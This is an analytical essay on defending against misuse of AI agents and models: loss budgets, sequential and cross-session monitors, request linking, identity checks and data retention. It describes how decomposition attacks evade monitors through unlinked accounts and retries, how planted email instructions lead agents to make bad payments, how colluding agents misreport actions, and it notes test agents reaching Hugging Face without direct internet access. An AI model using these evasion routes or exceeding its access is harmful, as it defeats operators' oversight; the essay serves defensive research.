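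Still, $459,000 is a lot to lose to an attacker. The ledger keeps the expected loss within what the company said it could bear, but it doesn't prevent theft. When Mohammadi also limited each agent to 5% of the budget, the attackers' total fell to $200,000, even with forty agents working together.

### Wrong prices and shared losses

The ledger's total is only as accurate as the charges entered in it. When Mohammadi set every charge at half its correct value, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed a problem. Setting charges at four times the correct value let only 5% of the proposed spending through, which was easier to notice. Mohammadi therefore recommends setting charges too high when in doubt, because somebody will complain about blocked orders.

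An attacker can also try to lower an action's charge against the limit by misdescribing the action. When colluding agents misreported final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. In Mohammadi's design, the software, not the agents, therefore identifies the type of action from the tool and the request. It charges anything it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply.

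Shared causes are a harder problem. The 52% charge assumes that the company usually recovers most of an order's value. In another test, the price alert also lowered recovery on every order at the same time, from an average of 75% to 25%. The average loss was then 75% of each order, well above the charge. A full ledger holds orders worth about $481,000 ($250,000/0.52), and if all of them had come from the alert, the expected loss would have been about $361,000. Exposure exceeded the tolerance in 59% of these runs.

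Raising the charges once the alert begins helps only if the software reacts almost immediately. When it took a tenth of the alert's length to react, 39% of runs still went over the limit, and when it took a fifth, the new charges were no better than the old ones.

The assumption that losses are independent already failed for runs that share a model and a mailbox. Mohammadi looked for the same pattern in AgentDojo, a public collection of test runs in which agents encounter planted instructions. On average, a planted instruction led to the same outside effect in 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents were working on different tasks. So when an email causes one agent to make a bad payment, other agents that read the same email may well do the same.

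A ledger with a minimum charge limits the total loss even when its charges are wrong. If the company recovered nothing, the orders in the full ledger would cost it $481,000, about 1.9 times its tolerance. That is a poor result, but unlike the possible loss under an 11-step cap, it doesn't grow with the number of agents or requests.

### The work a ledger blocks

With a budget equal to the tolerance, all the ordinary orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of the orders during it did. Many of the blocked orders were probably good, since prices were rising. The budget was then used up, so ordinary orders after the alert had to wait until the next period.

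Changing the size of the budget trades one problem for another. With half the budget, 93% of ordinary orders still went through. Doubling it left more room during the alert, but exposure exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

Dividing the budget among groups of agents works better. When one group goes wrong and uses up the whole budget, an innocent group sharing the ledger completes only 48% of its work. Capping each group at 60% of the budget raised that to 89%. Mohammadi also let a person approve up to fifty extra orders per period, which restored 93% of the ordinary work after the alert. This added $75,000 of exposure, recorded separately in the ledger as approved. Without such measures, an attacker who couldn't steal more could still stop everyone else from working by using up the budget.

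A budget that refills every hour limits a sudden burst but lets a patient attacker return each hour. In a test with three periods, 72% of a slow campaign got through because the budget refilled each period. A single budget for the whole time avoids the refills, but using it up early can block work for the rest of that time.

The simulation is good evidence that local limits don't together impose a shared limit, though this also follows from arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that a real company could run such a ledger. Mohammadi constructed the charges from the same distribution that generated the losses, whereas a company would have to estimate them from its own records. The ledger also requires a record of which agents belong to which principal.

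### Monitors that look for intent

A budget applies regardless of what anyone is trying to do. A stateful monitor instead gathers evidence about the purpose of a series of requests and can stop the series before it causes any measurable loss. The UK's new contactless rule similarly replaced a count with the provider's judgement of risk.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduced DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 harmful tasks with versions split into harmless-looking pieces. The tasks include questions, image requests and work for agents. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. The paper proposes a *sequential monitor*, a second, usually cheaper model that reads all the requests so far each time a new one arrives. A carefully instructed small model stopped 93% of the attacks, more than Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's o3-mini,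 while reducing cost by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the attacker mixed in many unrelated tasks, and the paper calls the problem "surprisingly easy".

A defence rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that blocked everything would stop every attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a false-alarm rate for the agent tasks. They took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from DecomposedHarm, each a series of requests (typically seven for the harmful ones), and had Google's Gemma 4 act as both the agent and the tools it called. They set each monitor to flag no more than 10% of the harmless conversations. A sequential monitor that read the whole conversation caught 95.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 78.4% for a monitor that read only the agent's latest message.

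The original claim therefore holds up quite well, but a 10% false alarm rate is high for a large service. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 conversations, the monitor would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks but could also flag up to 9,990 harmless conversations, so as few as one flag in a hundred or so might be correct. The provider could send flagged conversations to a stronger check, but it couldn't simply ban every flagged user.

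Pramod and colleagues also measured when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted a flag as well-timed if it fell between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one task, those points are message 25, when the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email, and message 68, when it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. The sequential monitor's first flag was well-timed in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor's in 50%. Nearly all the other flags came too early.

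An early flag still stops the attack, so it is less of a failure than this measure suggests. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, only one came when the conversation contained nothing harmful. The weakness is clearer when the agent refuses. The sequential monitor gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 to 9.3 out of 10 with nearly every model they tried. This is a false alarm for a service deciding whether to block an action, because no action is coming, but the flag might be useful to a service that wants to know what its users are trying to do.

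The same monitor did little better than guessing against prompt injection (AUC 0.52), because it judged the purpose of the tasks and the user's purpose was innocent. When Pramod and colleagues had it judge the agent's actions instead, its AUC rose to 0.985 for injections and fell only slightly for split tasks, from 0.960 to 0.952. A monitor's performance can therefore depend as much on what it judges as on how much it reads.

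### What the monitor has to see

The monitor receives all the pieces of each DecomposedHarm task in one conversation. If a user opened a new session for each piece, this kind of monitor would have only one harmless request to judge in each session, as in the DecompBench experiments.

A monitor can look across sessions, but this is harder. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that groups past conversations by similarity and shows the most relevant groups to a model that judges the new conversation. The test used fifty attacks, each spread over many conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every attacking one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor with a similar false-alarm rate caught 75% of the attacks. With a hundred harmless conversations for every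 attacking one, the two monitors' detection rates fell to 66% and 55%, respectively.

The advantage over a standard monitor is modest, and both monitors did worse when more harmless material surrounded the attack, as did Brown and colleagues' monitor. Sun and colleagues emphasise that such a monitor works only over the history available to it. An attacker can restrict that history by using unlinked accounts.

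A ledger needs much less information. Mohammadi's ledger doesn't use prompts at all, and it would work just as well if each order came from a new session, as long as all the orders drew on the same company's money.

### Harm with a price and harm without one

The budget is a better tool than a monitor that looks for harmful intent when a firm can put a price on the harm. No agent in Mohammadi's fleet is trying to hurt the company, and each has a good reason to buy, so the monitor would find nothing wrong. It would also miss an office assistant that misreads invoices. Financial losses are easy to add up, and a firm can say how much it is willing to lose.

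With much harmful information, scoring each answer separately can give a total of zero even when the answers together give away the secret, as with the two numbers that revealed the code to a safe. There may also be no acceptable total to set as the limit. A company can decide to risk $250,000 on supplier orders, but it can't sensibly decide to release a quarter of a weapon design. A monitor that recognises where the questions are heading is more likely to prevent harm in these cases, even with its false alarms.

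For some information, the firm knows exactly what it wants to protect. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each action is ordinary: an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it into a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. The paper's system keeps one record of sensitive data for the whole session, outside the agents. Before any action takes effect, the system checks whether the content includes anything from that record and whether it may go to that destination. In 1,220 test cases based on AgentDojo, the system caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and interrupted 2.0% of safe ones.

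This rule restricts where data may go, so it doesn't require setting a total or guessing intent. A copied salary is easy to recognise in an email, but a remark that the sales team earns more than the engineers would be harder to trace. The system can also check only the actions that pass through it. If the 2% false-alarm rate applied to each of the seven tool calls in the assistant's original run, about 13% of such runs would be interrupted for no reason.

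Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for money, data and lost service when losses have no common unit. A firm could, for instance, let its agents send out at most fifty customer records a month. That would stop someone from copying the whole customer list, though one record may be worth more than the other forty-nine combined.

### New limits for the invoice assistant

The office assistant started with an 11-step cap and an account holding $500,000. Suppose the firm pays sixty invoices a month. Fifty are for $300 or less and total $8,000, and the other ten are larger. The firm can tolerate losing $2,000 a month to wrong payments. Its two clerks share the work equally.

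| Limit | Counted for | Period | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Each run | One run | 200 |
| Payment without approval | Each payment, listed suppliers only | None | $300 |
| Total charges without approval | The firm | Any 30 days | $2,000 |
| Total charges without approval | Each clerk | Any 30 days | $1,200 |

The step cap now only stops runs that would never end. With the same hazards as before, 94% of runs complete their task within 200 steps. The risk of an out-of-scope effect rises from 1% to 4.7% per run, almost as high as it would be with no cap, so the other limits have to control the loss.

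A manager keeps the list of suppliers and enters each account number from a signed contract. If a false email says a supplier has changed banks, the assistant can pass the message on, but it can't pay the new account. A European Commission regulation similarly requires strong authentication when a customer changes a list of trusted payees, and lets the bank skip it for payments to anyone on the list.

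The firm counts 20% of each unapproved payment against the budget, because it expects to get back at least 80% of anything it pays a regular supplier by mistake. The fifty small invoices then use $1,600 of the $2,000 budget. If the firm counted the full amount, the budget would run out after a quarter of their value, and the clerks would spend the month asking for approvals. If no supplier returned anything, the most the firm could lose through these payments is $10,000 in any 30 days.

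The payment tool keeps the count outside the model. It reserves the charge against the budget before it sends a payment and releases it if the bank rejects the payment. It also refuses to pay the same invoice number twice, which protects the firm even if the assistant has lost its notes. Several copies of the assistant share one budget, and opening a new session does not reset it.

The manager approves the ten larger invoices. Each approval covers one supplier and one amount, and any change cancels it, as the EU regulation requires for the codes that authorise online payments. The regulation also allows one code for a batch, tied to the total and the named payees, so the manager could approve all ten at once. The single-action design would have needed about 140 requests a month for the same sixty invoices, at its old rate of seven requests for every three payments.

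An approval doesn't reset the budget, although entering a PIN does reset the counter on a contactless card. The PIN is evidence that the card hasn't been stolen, but approval of a large invoice is no evidence about the small payments before it. The budget covers any 30-day period rather than a calendar month, so nobody can use it up on the 31st and again on the 1st.

Over thirty runs, the assistant would cause about 1.4 out-of-scope effects on average. If each is a wrong payment of at most $300, the firm's expected loss is at most about $420, before any refunds. The old design made such effects less likely, but one wrong payment could have lost the firm the whole $500,000.

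The payment limits don't protect information, such as the prices one supplier charges or the firm's bank balance. To protect it, the assistant may email only the clerks and the suppliers' listed addresses, and the mail tool blocks any message to a supplier that contains another supplier's data. The firm could also add a monitor that checks the assistant's actions across all its sessions. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of conversations, an office with one conversation per working day would have about 25 false alarms a year, few enough for a manager to review.

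A dishonest clerk with a friend at a listed supplier can still submit false invoices for $300 each. The clerk's own limit of $1,200 in charges allows twenty of them, or $6,000 in 30 days, whether the clerk sends one request or twenty. Over a year, that would come to about $73,000. False invoices count against the budget in the same way as honest ones, so somebody other than the clerk has to compare the bank statement with what the firm received. If the clerk also borrows a colleague's login, the $1,200 limit no longer caps the fraud, but the $2,000 limit still covers both logins because it counts what leaves the firm's account.

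## When the service cannot tell which requests belong together

The firm can enforce a budget on its invoice assistant because every payment leaves the same bank account. A company that offers a model to the public has no such single place to monitor, and one customer can open many user accounts. To count anything across requests, the company first needs *linking*, which means establishing that several requests come from the same principal or serve the same task.

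### Identical records, different outcomes

Suppose two salary totals together reveal a manager's pay, and two accounts each ask a payroll service for one of them. Someone who holds both accounts learns the manager's pay, but a budget analyst and a union representative who hold one each do not. The service's records look the same in both cases.

Sun and colleagues analyse the case where a service can sort requests into *visible groups* by account, timing, network route and similar data, but can't see who combines the answers afterwards. These groups may not match the people behind the requests, since one person may use ten accounts or ten people may share one.

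They prove that a rule based only on the service's records must make the same decisions in both cases. If the rule ever lets both questions through, the records can't reveal whether an attack has succeeded. Interpreting the requests with better software or checking the model's draft answers doesn't help, because the service derives the results from the same records. The service needs separate evidence, such as proof of identity.

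### The price of stopping a single attempt

A service can still stop attacks if it also refuses ordinary users who ask the same questions. In a decomposition attack, the attacker needs every piece, so refusing one piece is enough. Suppose ten ordinary users ask for that piece for every attacker who does, and the service can't tell them apart. To be sure of stopping the attacker, it has to refuse all eleven. If it refuses such requests at random half the time, it stops half the attacks and refuses five of the ten ordinary users on average.

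Sun and colleagues prove that no rule can do better under these conditions. If the attacker makes one attempt at each piece and the service protects every task equally, the lowest possible success rate is

attack success = 1 − B / D

Here B is the expected number of ordinary requests the service refuses, and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. In their data, D is 1,998 of 11,393 ordinary requests (17.5%). A service that refuses at most 1% of them, about 114, can stop only 6% of attacks.

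The service can do much better if its ordinary users are familiar. Suppose all the ordinary requests for a piece come from one long-standing customer, such as a university department, while the attacker uses a new account for every request. The service chooses one piece of each task and refuses the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. The department loses one request for each task and is then familiar, but the attacker never gets the chosen piece. With the 91 tasks in the data, this rule refuses 91 ordinary requests, or 0.8%, and stops every attack.

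If every ordinary request also comes from a new account, the figure rises back to 17.5%. In 800 random arrangements between these extremes, with refusals limited to 1%, the median attack success rate was 80%. A service that gains many honest new customers every day does not match the favourable case.

### Retries

The advantage of having familiar customers shrinks quickly if the attacker can try again. The service has to keep refusing a persistent attacker, but ordinary users refused under the same rule also try again, which adds to the number of refusals. In the favourable case, with the 1% limit, at least 37% of attacks succeed with two attempts at each piece, and 92% succeed with sixteen.

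These figures include every refusal. If the service instead counts only the ordinary users who never get an answer, once each, retries don't worsen the trade-off for an ideal defence.

Most real defences let some versions of a request through, which gives retries another advantage. Let p be the probability that an attempt at a piece passes, and let R be the number of attempts the attacker can make at each piece. The chance of getting that piece is 1 − (1 − p)^R, and the chance of getting all the pieces is the product of these terms. For n pieces with the same p,

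attack success = [1 − (1 − p)^R]^n

For four pieces that each pass with probability 0.3, the results are:

| Attempts per piece | Chance of getting one piece | Chance of getting all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% |

A provider that tested only single attempts would think it stopped 99% of these attacks, but an attacker who never gave up would need only about 13 requests on average to succeed.

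The formula assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the next attempt. New accounts make this assumption more realistic, because the service can't connect the new attempt with the one it refused. If the service always refuses one of the pieces, retrying doesn't help, but then ordinary users can't get that piece either.

Refusals also help the attacker more than the service, because the attacker learns which wordings and accounts don't work, while the service doesn't learn whether it refused an attacker or a student. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, attackers who learned from earlier refusals had a median success rate of 99.4% with one attempt per piece, compared with 47.2% for attackers who used a fixed approach.

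### A test with 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues also tested practical defences. They started with programming tasks that had an unauthorised purpose and ran the code only in an isolated environment. Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 met four conditions: two commercial models refused the task outright, a local model with its refusals removed couldn't do it alone, the local model could split it into pieces that a commercial service would answer, and the combined answers passed automatic tests.

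The researchers then had models write requests for the same pieces of code in harmless contexts. They kept the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten of these ordinary requests, which left 365 pieces and 11,393 ordinary requests.

They compared ten policies: no defence, eight defences that a service could run, and one with perfect knowledge of which piece each request would provide. A policy could refuse at most 1% of the ordinary requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows some results for attackers who make one attempt at each piece. The last row is a reference that no real service could match.

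| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges a running summary of requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Perfect knowledge, one ledger for the whole service | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect knowledge, one ledger per visible group | 100% | 0% |
| Reference that sees who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

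The running summary was the best practical defence within the limits. A ledger for the whole service stops every attack, but it wrongly adds up answers that went to different people. A ledger for each visible group avoids this mistake, but it stops no attacks because the attacker uses a new account for every piece of the attack.

On 11 families of tasks that were new to the defences, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on one attempt and 100% on two. The defences did better when few ordinary users wanted the same pieces. With equal numbers of ordinary and attack requests, attack success against the running summary was 40% on one attempt but rose to 84% with five.

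Five of the eight practical defences were very good at telling requests for the sensitive pieces from unrelated requests, with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99, so failure to understand the requests was not the main problem. But these five did little better than guessing when they had to tell an attacker's request from an ordinary request for the same piece.

This follows largely from the design of the test. The researchers assigned the attacker's role evenly among requests for the same piece, so there was no difference a defence could detect. The test therefore shows what happens when attackers blend in completely, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers do so. The tasks and most of the competing requests were also synthetic.

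The 1% limit matters too. In one version of the test, requests for the sensitive pieces made up 0.061% of ordinary traffic, so a ledger that refused a quarter of them would refuse only about 0.016% of all ordinary requests. Sun and colleagues object that this calculation can make a heavy burden on users look light. I think they have a point, because the refusals all fall on the few people who need those answers. But if the capability is dangerous enough, a provider might reasonably accept these refusals and offer those people another way to access it.

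### Traces that attackers leave

A service can sometimes link a real attacker's requests even when they come from many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to collect Claude's answers as training material for their own models. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and made over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

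A provider can therefore link some accounts without checking anyone's identity. But these campaigns sent variations of similar prompts tens of thousands of times, and an attacker who needs only four answers leaves far less evidence.

The campaigns also show why counting by account is unreliable. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A limit on each account would have divided the campaign's requests among many separate counts, and it would have counted innocent customers' requests toward one another's limits.

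*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* gives some further reason for optimism. Its monitor groups similar conversations across accounts. Six testers who could see how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it. They often reused variations of an attack under new user names, which helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks as well as split tasks. Changes in vocabulary could still split an attack across several groups and delay its detection, so the researchers revised the monitor to examine related groups together.

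Sun and colleagues tested an adaptation of this method, and it blocked nothing within their limits. The results probably differ because of the harmless traffic. The original test mixed attacks with general coding and web conversations, whereas Sun and colleagues included ordinary users who wanted exactly the same code as the attacker. Grouping requests by similarity seems useful when the pieces of an attack are unusual, but not when many innocent people ask for them.

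### Searching for a shared aim

Questions that serve the same aim can look unrelated. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* gives the example of questions about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale sites. Together, the answers could help someone sell fake concert tickets.

The researchers first tested whether larger models give more useful pieces. A model with its refusals removed turned each of 600 harmful goals, drawn from 12 fields, into five neutral questions. The model under test answered them, and the model without refusals combined the answers. Four other models then judged which of two combined results would help more with the goal. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models tended to produce more useful results.

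Refusing part of a question didn't always help. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, but its partial refusals still contained relevant information. It fully refused only 1.8%. When the judges rated each combined result separately, GPT-5.2's received the highest average score.

The researchers also prove that as a model gets better at imitating its training data, the risk from combining its answers approaches the risk latent in that data. This result explains how larger models could become more dangerous in this way, but it doesn't prove that they must.

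The scores are weak evidence of real danger because no human experts checked them. Even the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the judges rewarded plausible text as well as workable help. The test also had no comparison with asking for the whole task directly.

As a defence, the researchers trained a small model to recognise questions that serve the same aim. For each new question, this model retrieves related questions from past sessions, and a second model judges them together. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the system caught 50% of the harmful cases when it retrieved one earlier question and 77% when it retrieved five. With five, 91% of its flags were correct. When the judge instead received five questions from the correct task, it caught 78%, so retrieval worked almost as well as perfect linking in this test.

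As with the sequential monitor, most flags would be false alarms on a public service, where very few questions are harmful.

Similar-looking questions reduced retrieval accuracy more than volume did. When the researchers hid the test questions among 50,000 real chatbot queries, the top result came from the correct task 96% of the time. Adding five similar-looking questions with different aims for each test question lowered this to 77%. When they also added other competing tasks, the best retrieval model was right 62% of the time for harmful tasks.

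The researchers don't know how common these attacks are, because finding out would require private logs. They also warn that attackers could spread questions over several accounts or providers, or add unrelated ones. The system might also combine harmless questions into an apparent plot. For example, four people may have asked the four questions about tickets, and the retrieval model cannot detect this. The researchers therefore propose the method for monitoring and for deciding which cases need a closer look, not as a complete defence.

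### Verified identity and the cost of a new account

The most direct remedy is for the service to know who holds each account. If each person could have only one, all of an attacker's pieces and retries would appear under the same account. A ledger for each account, which was useless in Sun and colleagues' test, could then work.

Customer checks are harder to apply to everyday use of a model than to its training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that checks on training usually concern large customers with long-running jobs, while everyday use involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs.

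Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its registration number. But an identity check links two accounts only if the provider compares the identities behind them. An attacker can also borrow or buy an identity, recruit a friend, or send some of the requests to a second provider.

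Another remedy is to charge for each new account, say $20. An honest user pays once. The attacker in the earlier example, who needs about 13 requests and uses a new account for each, pays about $270. That might stop someone who is just curious, but not someone who expects to steal $500,000. For the 24,000 accounts in the campaigns against Claude, the same fee would total $480,000. A fee therefore deters large campaigns better than small, valuable attacks. $20 is also a lot of money for some honest users.

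### Restricting a capability or its use

A provider can also restrict the dangerous capability itself. OpenAI announced a programme of this kind for computer security in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Approved defenders get fewer refusals for work such as analysing malicious software, while OpenAI continues to block activities such as stealing credentials. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check, and since September 2026 members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic goes further with some models, such as Claude Mythos 5, which its *Covered Models* lists as available only to approved partners.

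These programmes can create the favourable case in Sun and colleagues' analysis. Honest specialists become known to the provider, so it can refuse the same requests from everyone else while turning away fewer legitimate users. But this works only if the provider can identify a narrow set of dangerous requests. It can't require approval for every question a biology student might ask, even if some of those questions are pieces of a harmful task.

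An approval process can also exclude people who should be approved. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher describes passing the ID check and still being unable to join. Support staff reportedly had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, but any programme of this kind needs a workable appeal process. Anthropic's check requires a phone with a camera and rejects digital IDs and temporary paper IDs, so it may exclude people who lack the right document or device.

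If a model acts through tools, the provider or customer can limit where its results go. Sun and colleagues mention isolated environments, restricted tools and permissions for specific purposes. For example, an agent could analyse a firm's code inside an environment it can't send anything out of. The system can then check the combined result before anyone uses it. This doesn't work for ordinary chat, because a user can copy the answers and combine them elsewhere.

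### Privacy and stored requests

To link requests, a provider has to keep some information about them. This conflicts with *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the provider deletes a customer's requests and answers after processing them. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this arrangement, since their requests may contain other people's secrets.

Anthropic chose to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company's argument that retention is essential against "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular. In September 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing away from the requirement after complaints from business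 customers. It plans to offer them the privacy protections of zero retention through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. But according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, models such as Claude Fable 5.1 still require 30-day retention unless Anthropic has expressly exempted the customer.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting staff see their content. If it works, it would remove one of the main objections to monitoring across requests, but it would still have to determine which requests are related.

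A service can store every request without being able to link them. Sun and colleagues gave their ideal defender the complete history of requests, and it still couldn't tell who combined the answers. Services also keep logs for only a limited time. If an attacker sends four related requests eleven days apart, the last arrives after 33 days, by which time a 30-day log no longer contains the first.

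Identity checks further reduce privacy, because they can connect a person's name to everything they ask. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says its verification partner, Persona, holds the ID images and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. These promises limit misuse of the documents, but a user may still hesitate to ask about an illness or a legal problem from a verified account.

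Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. Such a credential could, for instance, show that two requests come from the same person without revealing who that is, but the provider could still build a profile of that person's questions. It seems most reasonable to require strong identification only for the most dangerous capabilities, where the possible harm justifies the loss of privacy and few users are affected.

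### A company's own agents

A firm that runs its own agents has a much easier problem. It issues the logins, so a clerk can't open twenty new accounts. It can also send every tool call through one gateway and count the calls there.

When the limit is on spending, the firm doesn't have to link the requests, because its budget covers all money that leaves the bank account. A single ledger for everyone is more practical in an office with two clerks than in a public service with millions of users, where answers to other people would soon use up any shared limit.

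The gateway helps only if the agents can't get around it. The agents in OpenAI's tests reached Hugging Face even though they had no direct internet access. Information is also harder to contain than money. Two clerks who may each see one of the salary totals can work out the manager's pay by talking to each other, unless the payroll system sets one limit for all staff combined.

A dishonest clerk could also use a public chatbot to prepare a false invoice, asking each question from a different account. The chatbot's provider might never connect the questions. But the payment still has to come from the firm's bank account, where it counts against the budget.
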